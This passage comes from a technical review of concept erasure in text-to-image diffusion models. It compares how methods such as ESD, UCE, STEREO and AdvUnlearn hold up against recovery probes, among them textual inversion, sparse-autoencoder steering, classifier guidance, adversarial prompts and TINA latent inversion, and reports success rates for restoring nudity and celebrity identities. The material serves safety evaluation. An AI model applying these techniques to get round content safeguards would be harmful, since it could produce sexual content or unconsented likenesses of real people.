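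ESD-x and ESD-u are the most informative pair to compare. They share a loss, Lu and colleagues trained both for 200 steps at the same learning rate, and their scores on concepts that were not erased are almost equal. But the learned embedding brought the concept back about half as often after ESD-u as after ESD-x. ESD-u leaves the key and value matrices unchanged, so every embedding produces the same keys and values as in the original model. The lower score must therefore come from what the edited layers do with image features. This is good evidence that ESD-u changes how the denoiser draws the concept, at least when prompted through text, though a score of 31.8% means the change is far from complete.

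The low scores at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret because textual inversion searches only text inputs, and in the earlier example with three embeddings, an edit blocked every possible text input without changing the image prior. STEREO trains the model to block such inputs, so its 6.3% could come from that blocking alone. The task-vector method scores nearly the same, 6.2%, without training against text inputs, so a change to the image model is the more natural explanation for its score.

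For gradient ascent, the textual inversion search may have failed. Textual inversion looks for an embedding that lowers the model's error on noisy pictures of the concept, and gradient ascent trains the model to raise that same error. Lu and colleagues' CLIP scores also suggest a failed search, because after gradient ascent the learned embedding scored only 22.7, while the concept's plain name scored 24.3. An automated search for adversarial prompts did better, with a CLIP score of 26.0 and a classification accuracy of 6.5%, so textual inversion's 0.6% accuracy understates what text can still recover from these models.

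### Removal or general damage

The methods that best resist textual inversion also do the most harm to other concepts. Lu and colleagues had each edited model generate ten pictures of each of the 12 concepts it was supposed to keep. Accuracy was 75.0% after UCE, 60.4% after the task-vector edit and 52.2% after gradient ascent. They give no figure for the original model, so UCE's score is the closest available baseline.

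A model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly, which could look like removal. A rough calculation suggests that this general damage doesn't fully explain the results. After gradient ascent, the model's accuracy on other concepts was 52.2, about 70% of UCE's 75.0. If the damage had affected the erased concept equally, and the model had otherwise been as vulnerable to textual inversion as UCE, the learned embedding would have reached about 70% of UCE's 71.2%, or 50%, but it reached 0.6%. The same calculation for task vectors gives 57%, compared with an actual 6.2%.

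The harm is therefore much greater for the target than for the average of the other concepts. But this average includes concepts that look nothing like a church, such as a tench and a chainsaw. An edit that made churches impossible to draw might do similar harm to castles and chapels, yet the average over 12 assorted concepts would barely change. Lu and colleagues suggest that large changes to the model's likelihoods may distort nearby concepts like these.

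The calculation also assumes that the embedding search works as well in the damaged model as in the original. Running textual inversion on an unerased concept would test this. If the search could still learn an embedding for a parachute after gradient ascent on churches, its failure with churches would be much stronger evidence that the edit had specifically reduced the model's ability to draw churches.

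### What appears in place of the concept

Lu and colleagues also saved versions of each model at several stages of erasure, prompted every version with the concept's name and compared the pictures. With gradient ascent and task vectors, pictures of the concept degraded gradually and became pictures of something similar. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the change was more abrupt and the replacements were more varied.

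The churches and castles example predicts this pattern if gradient ascent lowers p(z) and ESD changes p(c|z). In an earlier paper from the same group, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues call the consistent replacements "memory sinks". They generated 25 pictures per concept and converted them to CLIP image embeddings. They then measured how far the average embedding had moved from the original model's pictures and how widely the pictures were spread.

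They also checked whether training had created the replacements. They generated images of a replacement with the edited model, used them to learn an embedding for it in the original model, and found that the original could also generate it consistently. Gradient ascent had therefore redirected the prompt to something the original model could already generate, as would happen if the word still guided generation and only its usual images had become improbable.

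Neither pattern is conclusive by itself. Varied replacements show that the word no longer steers the model toward the concept, but they would also appear in the case described in the last row of the table of churches and castles, where churches are gone from the image prior too. ESD's training target should also produce varied pictures, whether or not the edit makes the concept less likely elsewhere. The tracing results therefore give little reason to class ESD-u, which halved the success of textual inversion, with ESD-x.

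A text edit alone can also produce a consistent replacement. If a developer used UCE to map "church" to "castle", the model would draw castles for "church" while keeping all its knowledge of churches. The loss in gradient ascent doesn't specify a replacement, so removal is a better explanation when that method produces a consistent one.

### Returning the concept's features to the edited model

Textual inversion depends on a search over text. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether two representative erasure methods could be reversed, and later work cites them for finding that light fine-tuning can bring erased behaviour back. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) change the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs, without changing the prompts or the weights.

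Shi and colleagues' test, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a long list of activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. They trained these networks only on activations from the original model. They then ran the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. In the original model, some features responded much more to the cat than to the dog. The test selects the features for which this difference shrank most after erasure.

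It combines the selected features, at the strength they had in the original model, into a fixed direction v for each of three blocks of the denoiser. As the edited model generates a picture, the test changes the activations h at every position in those blocks to

h′ = h + s·v

where s sets the strength. The direction stays the same for every prompt and starting latent, and the test scenes are different from those used to construct it. As a control, Shi and colleagues gave the same set of strengths to an equal number of randomly chosen features.

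The test covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five of the methods, including ESD-x and UCE, changed only cross-attention weights, and the sixth was ESD-u. An automatic detector checked whether the concept had returned. Success rates for some of the concepts are below. The random control scored 0.08 or less in all of these cases.

| Concept | ESD-x | UCE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
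| Cat | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Fire hydrant | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Truck | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Bicycle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nudity | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Seurat's style | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Monet's style | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average score over all 13 concepts is 0.49 for ESD-x, 0.47 for UCE and 0.28 for ESD-u. ESD-u scores lower than ESD-x on every concept except bicycles and Monet, where the two tie. This agrees with the textual-inversion results, which come from a quite different kind of test, so edits to image layers seem to make a concept harder to bring back.

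The random control rules out that any disturbance of the same kind would recover the concept. Directions built for the wrong concept also had little effect, with an average success rate of 0.04 across the cases tested. These controls don't show how much of the recovered concept came from the edited model, because v carries information from the original model.

The figures also overstate how reliably the concepts return. Shi and colleagues tested each combination of concept and method with two rules for choosing blocks, and the table gives the better result. After ESD-u, five concepts (bicycle, truck, nudity, Seurat's style and the Stormtrooper character) met their standard for recovery with one rule, and none did with the other. They also settled some parts of the procedure after seeing results from the test scenes, and they describe this set of results as exploratory.

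When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new pictures for cats after UCE, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 (0.15), compared with none for the random control. That is far below 0.76 and close to the 0.10 for ESD-u in the earlier results. Much of the sharp contrast on cats may therefore come from the choice of procedure. The overall gap between ESD-x and ESD-u is based on more concepts, but nobody has repeated that comparison with the procedure fixed in advance.

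Whether an edit targets cross-attention or image layers does not by itself predict whether the concept can be recovered. After ESD-u edited image layers, the detector still found a bicycle in every test picture, though the pictures were poor, with repeated bicycle frames crowding out the person the prompt had asked for. The edited layers downstream of the added direction could still turn it into recognisable bicycle parts, so ESD-u had not destroyed all of the machinery for drawing them.

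The results for Monet's style contradict the first half. The style did not return after any of the six methods, including the five that changed only cross-attention. UCE doesn't change the convolution or self-attention weights, so it cannot have erased Monet's brushwork from those layers, and the test must have missed it. One reason is that the detector recognised Monet's style in only 47% of the original model's own pictures. Another is that the test used only a few sparse features. When Shi and colleagues used the full average difference between activations with and without the concept, Monet's brushwork did return. A failed recovery is therefore weak evidence of removal, and so is the score of 0.10 for cats after ESD-u.

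## What the model produces when no prompt names the concept

Textual inversion and SAE-Audit both bring a concept back by supplying an embedding or a set of activations. A more direct test of the image prior is to give the original and edited models an empty prompt, generate many pictures from random starting latents, and count how many show the erased concept. If an edit removed churches from the image prior, the edited model should produce far fewer pictures of them than the original.

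No published study appears to have counted how often erased models produce the concept from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues generated more than 100,000 pictures while evaluating seven erasure methods, but their preprint gives no counts for the empty prompt. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from experiments whose prompts named the concept.

### Counting rare pictures

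The count needs a large sample, because an empty prompt can lead to any subject in the training data. If a concept appears in a fraction p of pictures, the probability that n pictures all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the original model draws a church in 0.1% of the pictures it makes from an empty prompt. The chance that 1,000 such pictures contain no church is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 3,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding no churches in 1,000 pictures from an edited model is therefore weak evidence that the edit removed the concept, since the original model would often give the same result.

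A partial loss is even harder to detect. If an edit halved the frequency of churches from 0.1% to 0.05%, a researcher would need about 47,000 pictures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The classifier that counts the churches also makes mistakes. If it mislabels 0.5% of other pictures as churches, a sample of 10,000 with 10 real churches will also yield about 50 false ones.

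Deterministic sampling reduces the number of pictures needed to test each edited model. The researcher first collects about 100 starting latents from which the original model produces a church. If churches appear in 0.1% of pictures, this takes about 100,000 pictures, but only once, and each edited model then needs just 100 runs. If an edit preserves the empty prompt's keys and values in every cross-attention layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, the edited model must reproduce all 100 churches. If it reproduces only 40, the edit has changed what the empty prompt produces. Other starting latents may now produce churches, however, so the researcher would also need to check a random sample of those.

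### Comparing noise predictions

Researchers could avoid the problem of rare events by comparing the two models' noise predictions. They would add noise to existing pictures of churches and give both denoisers the same noisy latent with the empty prompt. The gap between the two outputs is

g = ε′(zₜ,t,∅) − ε(zₜ,t,∅)

For perfectly trained models, it is possible to work out how large this gap should be after complete removal. Let q be the probability that a noisy latent came from a picture of a church. The weighted average that makes up the original model's empty-prompt prediction then has two parts, one for churches and one for everything else:

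ε(z,t,∅) = q·ε_church + (1 − q)·ε_other

Taking churches out of the image prior leaves only ε_other, so the gap is

g = q·(ε_other − ε_church)

At the start of generation, when q is about 0.1%, completely removing the concept changes the prediction by only 0.1% of the difference between ε_other and ε_church. Once a half-formed church is visible in the latent, q might be 90%, and the change is then 90% of that difference. Testing the model on noisy pictures of churches can therefore reveal a removal that is almost undetectable from random starting latents.

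The gap can also be written as

g = −[q/(1 − q)]·[ε_church − ε(z,t,∅)]

This has the same form as the push in ESD's training target, with η equal to q/(1 − q). ESD applies a push of constant strength to the prompt that names the concept. Removing the concept from the image prior would require a push on the empty prompt that grows stronger as the church takes shape.

A large gap doesn't prove removal, because an edit that damages every prediction would also produce one. A fair test would repeat the measurement on noisy pictures of other subjects, including similar ones such as castles, and check whether g points away from churches. Small gaps can add up over 50 denoising steps, so researchers would still need to look at finished pictures.

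No published study appears to report this measurement for concept images either, although several come close. Gandikota and colleagues made pictures of the difference between the concept prediction and the empty-prompt prediction, but only for the original model. *All but One* (2023) includes an "unconditional loss term" that compares the gradients of log p(z) in two models. Those gradients are rescaled empty-prompt predictions, so the term contains the gap g, but the paper uses it in training and doesn't report it as a test result.

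Shi and colleagues used UCE to erase cats from a model, then compared the original and edited models on identical latents. Using prompts with words, they measured how much of the difference in internal activations between cat prompts and dog prompts survived in selected features. At the three places they measured, the median feature kept about 10%, 3% and 13% of its original difference. The word "cat" had therefore lost most of its effect on those features, which is the aim of UCE, but this result doesn't show what the edited model does with an empty prompt.

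Their comparison also shows why the latents must match. Once two models start producing different pictures, differences in their activations partly reflect those pictures. When each model followed its own path from noise to picture, the procedure listed the ten most suppressed features at each of three places, but only two, two and four of them were also on the lists from matched latents.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, compare the weights themselves. Their program, TRACER, identifies which concepts a developer has erased by examining the difference between the original and edited weights. The formula for a UCE edit with one erased concept shows why this can work. The change in each matrix is a column vector multiplied by cᵀ, where c is the concept's embedding, so

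(W′ − W)ᵀ(W′ − W) ∝ c·cᵀ

The only direction in this product is that of c, and a search through a vocabulary can find the matching word. The edit therefore leaves a record of the concept's name, but that record doesn't show whether the model can still draw the concept. Deng and colleagues don't test this. TRACER passes prompts through the denoiser with one fixed latent at several noise levels to find what inputs the changed layers receive, but it never runs the sampling loop or decodes an image.

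### Steering with an outside classifier

Classifier guidance offers a way to look for a rare concept in the image prior without waiting for it to turn up. It uses an outside network, f(z,t), which estimates the probability that a noisy latent shows the concept. At each denoising step, the sampler changes the latent slightly in the direction that raises this probability. Combined with the empty prompt, the rule is

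ε̂ = ε(z,t,∅) − s·√(1−αₜ)·∇log f(z,t)

where the gradient is with respect to z and s sets the strength. In terms of Bayes' rule, the denoiser supplies p(z) and the outside classifier takes the place of p(c|z), which the edit may have changed. If the image prior still contains churches, even at 0.1%, the classifier can steer the sampler towards them. If it doesn't, the classifier pulls towards latents that the denoiser treats as improbable, and the two work against each other.

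The classifier must give useful gradients on latents that are mostly noise. According to *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023), developers either train a special classifier on noisy inputs or apply an ordinary one to a rough one-step estimate of the finished image, and using that estimate gives misaligned gradients. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on noisy latents, with the timestep as an input.

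This probe appears in the final NeurIPS version of their paper. According to a summary on the website Papernotes, the table shows the share of pictures in which a separate classifier recognised the erased object. The last column combines classifier guidance with extra noise during sampling. The summary has no figures for ESD-u.

| Method | Classifier guidance | Classifier guidance and extra noise |
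|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

For ESD-x and UCE, the combined probe recovered the concept in about three-quarters of pictures, so their denoisers could still render it when something other than the prompt guided them toward it. After the task-vector edit, textual inversion recovered the concept only 6.2% of the time, but the outside classifier recovered it about five times as often. At least some of the apparent removal must therefore have come from the limits of searching through text.

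Lu and colleagues tried 24 guidance strengths, and a strong enough classifier might add some features of the concept to the latent by itself. The low score for gradient ascent is some evidence against this, because a classifier that could produce the objects by itself should also have produced them after gradient ascent. But gradient ascent also damaged the model's pictures of other subjects, and a damaged denoiser may ruin the features the classifier adds.

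### Finishing a picture that the original model began

Lu and colleagues also tested whether an edited model could finish a picture of the concept. The original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model ran the rest from the unfinished latent. The original model's pictures scored 78.0%.

| Method | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% |
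| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% |

When it started from random noise, the UCE model generated the concept 4.4% of the time. When the original model did the first tenth of the denoising and the UCE model did the rest, the rate rose to 42.7%. Much of UCE's effect therefore occurs at the start of denoising, when the latent contains little information and the image depends mostly on the prompt.

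The result for ESD-u partly fits the earlier suggestion that its training does more to keep the model from starting a church than from finishing one. Its score rose from 1.0% with random noise to 32.5% after five original steps, but five more steps added only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 19.4 for UCE. ESD-u seems to have weakened the model's ability to finish a church as well, which agrees with its lower scores under textual inversion and SAE-Audit.

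STEREO's increase from 3.2% to 21.2% suggests that training against adversarial text left part of the visual ability in place, but the model needs a more complete outline to show it. STEREO scores a similar 20.3% with classifier guidance and extra noise. A researcher who stopped at five steps would have grouped STEREO with gradient ascent.

The unfinished latents contain information from the original model, so an edited model that finishes the concept might not have been able to draw it alone. But the latents don't fully determine the outcome, since after five steps by the original model, the model edited with UCE finished the concept about 39 times as often as the one edited with gradient ascent.

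Inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture, gave less useful results. Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of pictures of each concept and had the edited models fill it. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% for gradient ascent to 69.1% for UCE and ESD-x, compared with 77.7% for the original model. But the square covered only about 19% of the picture, and the classifier processed the whole picture, so it could often recognise a church from the uncovered parts.

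CLIP scores for the covered square alone avoid that problem. They were 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u, compared with 29.5 for the original model. ESD-u did worse than gradient ascent at filling in the concept, although it was far better at finishing pictures from an unfinished latent.

### Adding noise during sampling

Lu and colleagues also tried to bring concepts back by adding random noise after each denoising step, in larger amounts than ordinary samplers use. The concept appeared in 30.7% of the selected pictures for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u, 21.9% for UCE, 13.0% for RECE, 11.0% for the task-vector method, 2.67% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO.

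Lu and colleagues support the probe with a mathematical argument that random noise gives the sampler a nonzero probability of reaching latents that show the concept. They assume that the model still makes useful predictions for some of those latents, so their argument explains how noise could reveal remaining knowledge but doesn't prove that any remains. That probability may also be too small to matter in practice.

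The measured effect of the unusual noise is smaller than the scores suggest. Lu and colleagues also ran three of the edited models with two ordinary samplers that add random noise. With these, UCE already scored 16.9% and 18.3%, ESD-x 20.4% and 20.6%, and ESD-u 13.0% and 13.8%. For UCE, the unusual noise therefore added less than 4 percentage points to the higher of these two scores. How much the scores depend on the sampler may be more surprising, since Lu and colleagues put the rate under deterministic sampling close to 0%.

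The probe also had more chances to succeed, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures with different noise settings for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. If each picture independently had a 1% chance of showing the concept, and CLIP always rated a success highest when there was one, the concept would appear in 21% of the selected pictures. CLIP's ratings can also be wrong. When Shi and colleagues ran their own best-of-24 noise probe, a CLIP-based detector counted some completely black pictures as successes until they added a filter for them.

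Even so, the low scores for gradient ascent and STEREO are informative, because the same selection favoured them too. With the same prompt and starting noise, the probe also succeeded in some cases where text searches had failed.

### How the prompt affects these results

None of these probes is an established test of the empty prompt. Lu and colleagues state on their project page that visual context and added noise recovered concepts "using the original prompt", so the denoiser still received the concept's name. They don't state there which prompt they used with classifier guidance. When the prompt names the concept, each score reflects both what the denoiser can draw and any effect the name still has, and that effect depends on the erasure method.

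Lu and colleagues used the empty prompt as UCE's target, so an erased name should act much like an empty prompt. With ordinary noisy samplers, however, UCE's average accuracy over the ten erased objects was at least 16.9%. The classifier gives each picture only one top label, so the average could be at most 10% if the names had no effect and all ten edited models had the same image prior. The names must therefore still have steered the pictures towards their concepts, unless the edits somehow made these objects more common in the image prior.

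ESD-x and ESD-u train the model so that naming a concept in the prompt steers the image away from it. An edited model might then fail to complete an image of a church when the prompt names the church, even though it could complete the same image with an empty prompt. The completion scores for the two ESD variants may therefore understate what their denoisers can do.

After erasure by gradient ascent, the model produces consistent replacement pictures, which suggests that the concept's name in the prompt still guides it towards the concept, or as near as it can get. If so, a score of 1.1% is stronger evidence that the image prior changed than the same score with an empty prompt would be, because the model failed even when given both the name and an unfinished picture.

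Repeating the completion test with an empty prompt would remove the name's influence and take no more computation. It would need a new baseline, because without a prompt even the original model would turn some unfinished churches into something else. If an edit changes only W_K and W_V and preserves the empty prompt's keys and values, the edited model's output will match the original's. The test would be most useful for ESD-u, STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent, where the result can't be derived algebraically.

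## What happens when text-robust models are given chosen latents

In their completion test, Lu and colleagues gave each edited model a latent that the original model had partly denoised, and kept the concept's name in the prompt. A latent attack goes further: the attacker chooses the starting latent and leaves the prompt empty, so no text names the concept. If models that resist text attacks also resist chosen latents, training against text attacks probably changes how a model generates images. If they fail against chosen latents, a good score against text attacks is weak evidence about the layers that process image features.

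### How attacks on text led to text-robust erasure

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues examined the seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. They suspected that these methods filter inputs and leave the concept in the model. Their Concept Inversion technique replaces the erased name in the prompt with an embedding found by textual inversion. It raised a classifier's average accuracy over ten object classes from 0.2% to 60.1% for ESD and from 2.9% to 59.4% for UCE.

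The learned embeddings also produced the erased concept in the original model. Pham and colleagues take this as further evidence that erasure had only moved the concept to other embeddings. They supported their comparison of well and poorly represented concepts by training two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second training set. Textual inversion again did much worse at producing the missing digit.

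Other attackers searched for prompts made of real tokens, which anyone can type. Xiang and colleagues describe the best known of these attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk, as a search for a prompt under which the edited model accurately predicts the noise in a picture of the concept. The search needs the model's weights, but the resulting prompt is ordinary text that should also work on a hosted copy of the same model.

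Developers responded by building the search into the erasure. They look for text that brings the concept back, erase that too, and repeat. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do this with algebra. Their method, RECE, starts from a model edited with UCE. Let W be one of the original key or value matrices, W′ its edited version and c the concept's embedding. RECE looks for the embedding e that minimises

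Σ ‖W′e − Wc‖²

where the sum runs over the key and value matrices in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. The solution is the embedding whose effect on the edited model comes closest to the effect that c used to have. RECE erases e with UCE's formula and searches again, with a penalty on the length of e to protect unrelated concepts. The whole procedure takes about three seconds. On the I2P prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

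In the earlier example with three embeddings, this search would find 2u, the doubled "chapel" embedding that still had the old effect of "church". Erasing 2u would remove that effect. But the search covers only text embeddings, and every repair changes only W_K and W_V. The empty prompt's embedding doesn't have the effect of the word "church", so the search criterion gives no reason to select it. The search also can't find a starting latent from which the model draws a church without a prompt for one.

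AdvUnlearn uses training instead of algebra. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, set up two nested problems. The inner one searches near the concept's prompt for a variant, c*, that brings the concept back. The outer one applies the ESD loss to c* and adds a penalty for changes to ordinary prompts p:

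γ·average of ‖ε′(z,t,p) − ε(z,t,p)‖²

Without this penalty, training against adversarial prompts lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 73.2% to 43.5% but raised the Fréchet Inception distance from 18.2 to 26.5. Zhang and colleagues recommend applying the method to the text encoder, and found that other diffusion models could use the same encoder. AdvUnlearn uses noisy latents to compute its loss but never searches for a latent that would bring the concept back.

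Xiang and colleagues group STEREO, a two-stage method from 2025, with RECE and AdvUnlearn as methods designed to withstand adversarial prompts and embeddings.

### The user these methods guard against

Searching for attacks only through text is sensible for a hosted image generator, where the user controls only the prompt and the operator's program draws the starting noise. Zhang and colleagues aimed to defend against attackers who alter prompts. If their method makes those attacks fail more often, the service is safer. This holds even if the denoiser could still generate the erased concept from a chosen latent, because users can't supply one.

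The usual argument for erasure concerns users who can do more than write prompts. Gong and colleagues recommend changing the weights because anyone who downloads an open model can switch off its safety filter. The same person can also supply any embedding or latent, replace an edited text encoder with the original, or retrain the model. Pham and colleagues exclude retraining from their tests because fine-tuning on enough example images trivially brings a concept back.

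Inversion isn't a very useful attack, even for someone with the model's weights. It starts from a picture of the concept and at best produces a close copy, so the attacker must already have the picture. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical reason to test it: image-editing programs often invert a user's picture before changing it. But inversion is mainly of interest as a way to examine the model without using words.

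### Tracing a picture back to its starting latent

Deterministic sampling turns a starting latent into a picture, and inversion tries to run the same calculation backwards. Solving the DDIM rule for the noisier of two neighbouring latents gives

zₜ = aₜ·zₜ₋₁ + bₜ·ε(zₜ,t,c)

where aₜ = √(αₜ/αₜ₋₁) and bₜ = √(1−αₜ) − aₜ·√(1−αₜ₋₁). Both depend only on the noise levels. The program compresses a picture into a clean latent z₀, uses the rule to find z₁, and continues until it reaches the noisiest latent.

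The equation is difficult to solve because zₜ appears on both sides. Calculating zₜ requires the denoiser's prediction, which itself depends on zₜ. Standard inversion instead uses the prediction made from the previous latent, ε(zₜ₋₁,t−1,c), assuming that predictions change little from one step to the next.

Suppose the latent is a single number, with zₜ₋₁ = 1, aₜ = 0.9 and bₜ = 0.4, and the network always predicts half the latent it receives. The exact rule is then zₜ = 0.9 + 0.2·zₜ, so zₜ = 1.125. The shortcut gives 0.9 + 0.4·0.5 = 1.1. Sampling from 1.125 leads back to exactly 1, but sampling from 1.1 leads to about 0.978.

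The choice of prompt also matters on an erased model, because a prompt that names the concept makes the program rely on the response that the developer changed. In an ESD model, for example, the name pushes the picture away from the concept, and guidance multiplies that push when the program regenerates the picture. Xiang and colleagues tried standard inversion with the concept's name on an ESD model from which the tench, a freshwater fish, had been erased, and recovered the fish in 30% of cases.

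The empty prompt avoids this problem. It doesn't trigger the model's response to the concept's name, and guidance has no effect. But the shortcut's errors become more serious. According to Xiang and colleagues, a meaningful prompt normally keeps the predictions on course, and without one the small errors build up. If each of 50 steps added the same error and enlarged the existing error by 5%, the total would be about 209 times the error of a single step. In their tests, standard inversion with an empty prompt preserved the layout of a painting but lost Van Gogh's brushwork.

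TINA, their method, does without the shortcut. At each step it looks for a latent that satisfies the exact rule, by reducing the mismatch

‖aₜ·zₜ₋₁ + bₜ·ε(zₜ,t,∅) − zₜ‖²

Under this self-consistency rule, putting the right zₜ into the denoiser must give the same zₜ back. In the example with single numbers, TINA would replace 1.1 with 1.125. The edited model's weights stay fixed throughout. The same model then generates a picture from the final latent, again with an empty prompt, and a classifier checks the picture for the concept. TINA recovered the tench from the ESD model in 70% of cases, compared with 24% for EasyInv, another improved inversion method, using the same empty prompt.

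### How text-robust models respond to chosen latents

Xiang and colleagues ran their nudity test on eight edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model generated the target pictures from I2P prompts. The attack success rate is the share of attempts whose output a classifier labels as the erased concept. Besides methods already described, the test included Forget-Me-Not, which reduces the attention that the concept's tokens receive, and MACE, which can erase many concepts at once. The learned embeddings come from Concept Inversion.

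| Erasure method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | TINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.89% | 54.93% | 97.89% |
| MACE | 81.69% | 50.00% | 92.96% |
| UCE | 78.87% | 49.30% | 82.39% |
| ESD | 76.05% | 74.65% | 82.39% |
| RECE | 63.38% | 66.90% | 80.28% |
| STEREO | 25.35% | 16.90% | 80.99% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.24% | 76.76% | 78.87% |
| SalUn | 13.38% | 2.82% | 71.13% |

UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded about seven times as often against Forget-Me-Not as against SalUn, while for TINA the ratio was only 1.4. Chosen latents still succeeded in 71% to 81% of attempts against the three models that best resisted adversarial prompts.

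However, the methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns. RECE and STEREO swap places, but their TINA scores differ by only one picture out of 142. So for nudity, models that resist prompts better also tend to resist latents better, though they differ much less in their resistance to latents.

This order changed in later tests. Xiang and colleagues repeated the nudity experiment with TINA+, which also constrains the size of the latents during inversion. STEREO's rate rose to 97.46%, the same as UCE's. The rates for AdvUnlearn, ESD and SalUn were 92.37%, 86.44% and 73.73%. The percentages fit a set of 118 pictures instead of 142, so some of the change may come from the choice of pictures.

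The difference between the two kinds of resistance is clearer in the results for objects. The table gives averages over churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, with 50 target pictures of each for TINA+. It also includes SPM, which inserts small adapters into the model, and EraseDiff, a general unlearning method.

| Erasure method | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 99.5% | 89.5% |
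| SPM | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| ESD | 50.5% | 78.0% |
| SalUn | 49.0% | 82.5% |
| EraseDiff | 43.5% | 84.5% |
| Scissorhands | 10.0% | 86.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.5% | 85.0% |
| STEREO | 6.0% | 72.5% |

Adversarial prompts worked about six times as often against ESD as against AdvUnlearn, but chosen latents worked slightly less often against ESD. Scissorhands and SPM scored 79 percentage points apart under UnlearnDiffAtk but almost the same under TINA+. A model's resistance to adversarial prompts therefore did not reliably predict its resistance to chosen latents.

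STEREO has the lowest score in both columns, and it also did relatively well on artistic style. UnlearnDiffAtk never recovered Van Gogh's style after STEREO erased it, and TINA recovered it in 44% of attempts, compared with between 70% and 80% for the other seven methods in that test. In the failed attempts, the picture kept its composition but lost the brushwork and colours. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's adversarial training may also have disturbed the model's internal visual representations, and that a style is easier to disrupt than an object because the model encodes it more diffusely. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that STEREO models seldom finished a picture that the original model had begun.

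Text attacks did not beat STEREO on identities either. Xiang and colleagues erased three celebrities one at a time and made 50 attempts at each with TINA+. They counted an attempt as successful only if a face-recognition program's top match was the right person.

| Erased identity | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | ESD, TINA+ | STEREO, UnlearnDiffAtk | STEREO, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 98% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
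| Elon Musk | 100% | 98% | 0% | 46% |
| Adam Lambert | 92% | 94% | 0% | 64% |

The other four text attacks tested also scored 0% against STEREO, but learned embeddings were not tested. STEREO blocked every tested text attack for both Taylor Swift and Elon Musk. It roughly halved the success of chosen latents for Musk but had almost no effect on it for Swift. Text-robust training can therefore make latent attacks harder, but the effect varies widely between concepts.

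### The awkward case of AdvUnlearn

In the nudity experiment, AdvUnlearn is vulnerable to a text attack as well as to chosen latents. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 23.24% of the time, but textual inversion, which learns an embedding, reaches 76.76%, just three pictures fewer than TINA's 78.87%. Most of the gap between UnlearnDiffAtk and TINA is therefore between two kinds of text attack. AdvUnlearn's inner search stays close to the original prompt, while textual inversion can settle on any embedding.

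Choosing the latents made more difference for Van Gogh's style. Against AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2% of attempts, a learned embedding in 44% and TINA in 70%. STEREO is a clearer example of text robustness than AdvUnlearn, because neither kind of text attack succeeded against it in more than 25% of attempts on nudity, style or tench. SalUn resisted both on nudity, but a learned embedding recovered the tench in 58% of attempts.

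A low score for learned embeddings can also come from a poor attack. Against ESD, learned embeddings recovered Van Gogh's style in 8% of attempts, compared with 32% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Xiang and colleagues noticed that the learned embedding tended to produce portraits of Van Gogh himself instead of pictures in his style.

The recommended form of AdvUnlearn does not edit the denoiser, so a successful inversion is unsurprising. It shows only that the original denoiser can still generate the target picture when given a possibly altered embedding for the empty prompt.

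Because AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser intact, its results also give a rough baseline for how well inversion works. For the four objects, TINA+ succeeded in 85.0% of attempts against AdvUnlearn and 72.5% against STEREO. With 200 pictures for each method, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. STEREO has probably changed something in the denoiser that matters for these objects, even though most attempts still succeed. ESD's 78.0% is too close to AdvUnlearn's score to support the same conclusion.

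### Independent evidence from M-ErasureBench

Weng and colleagues published their benchmark in December 2025, three months before TINA appeared. They tested ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains small modules added to the denoiser against adversarial prompts. The concepts were ten common classes, including airplanes, dogs and trucks, and the original model generated 150 pictures of each.

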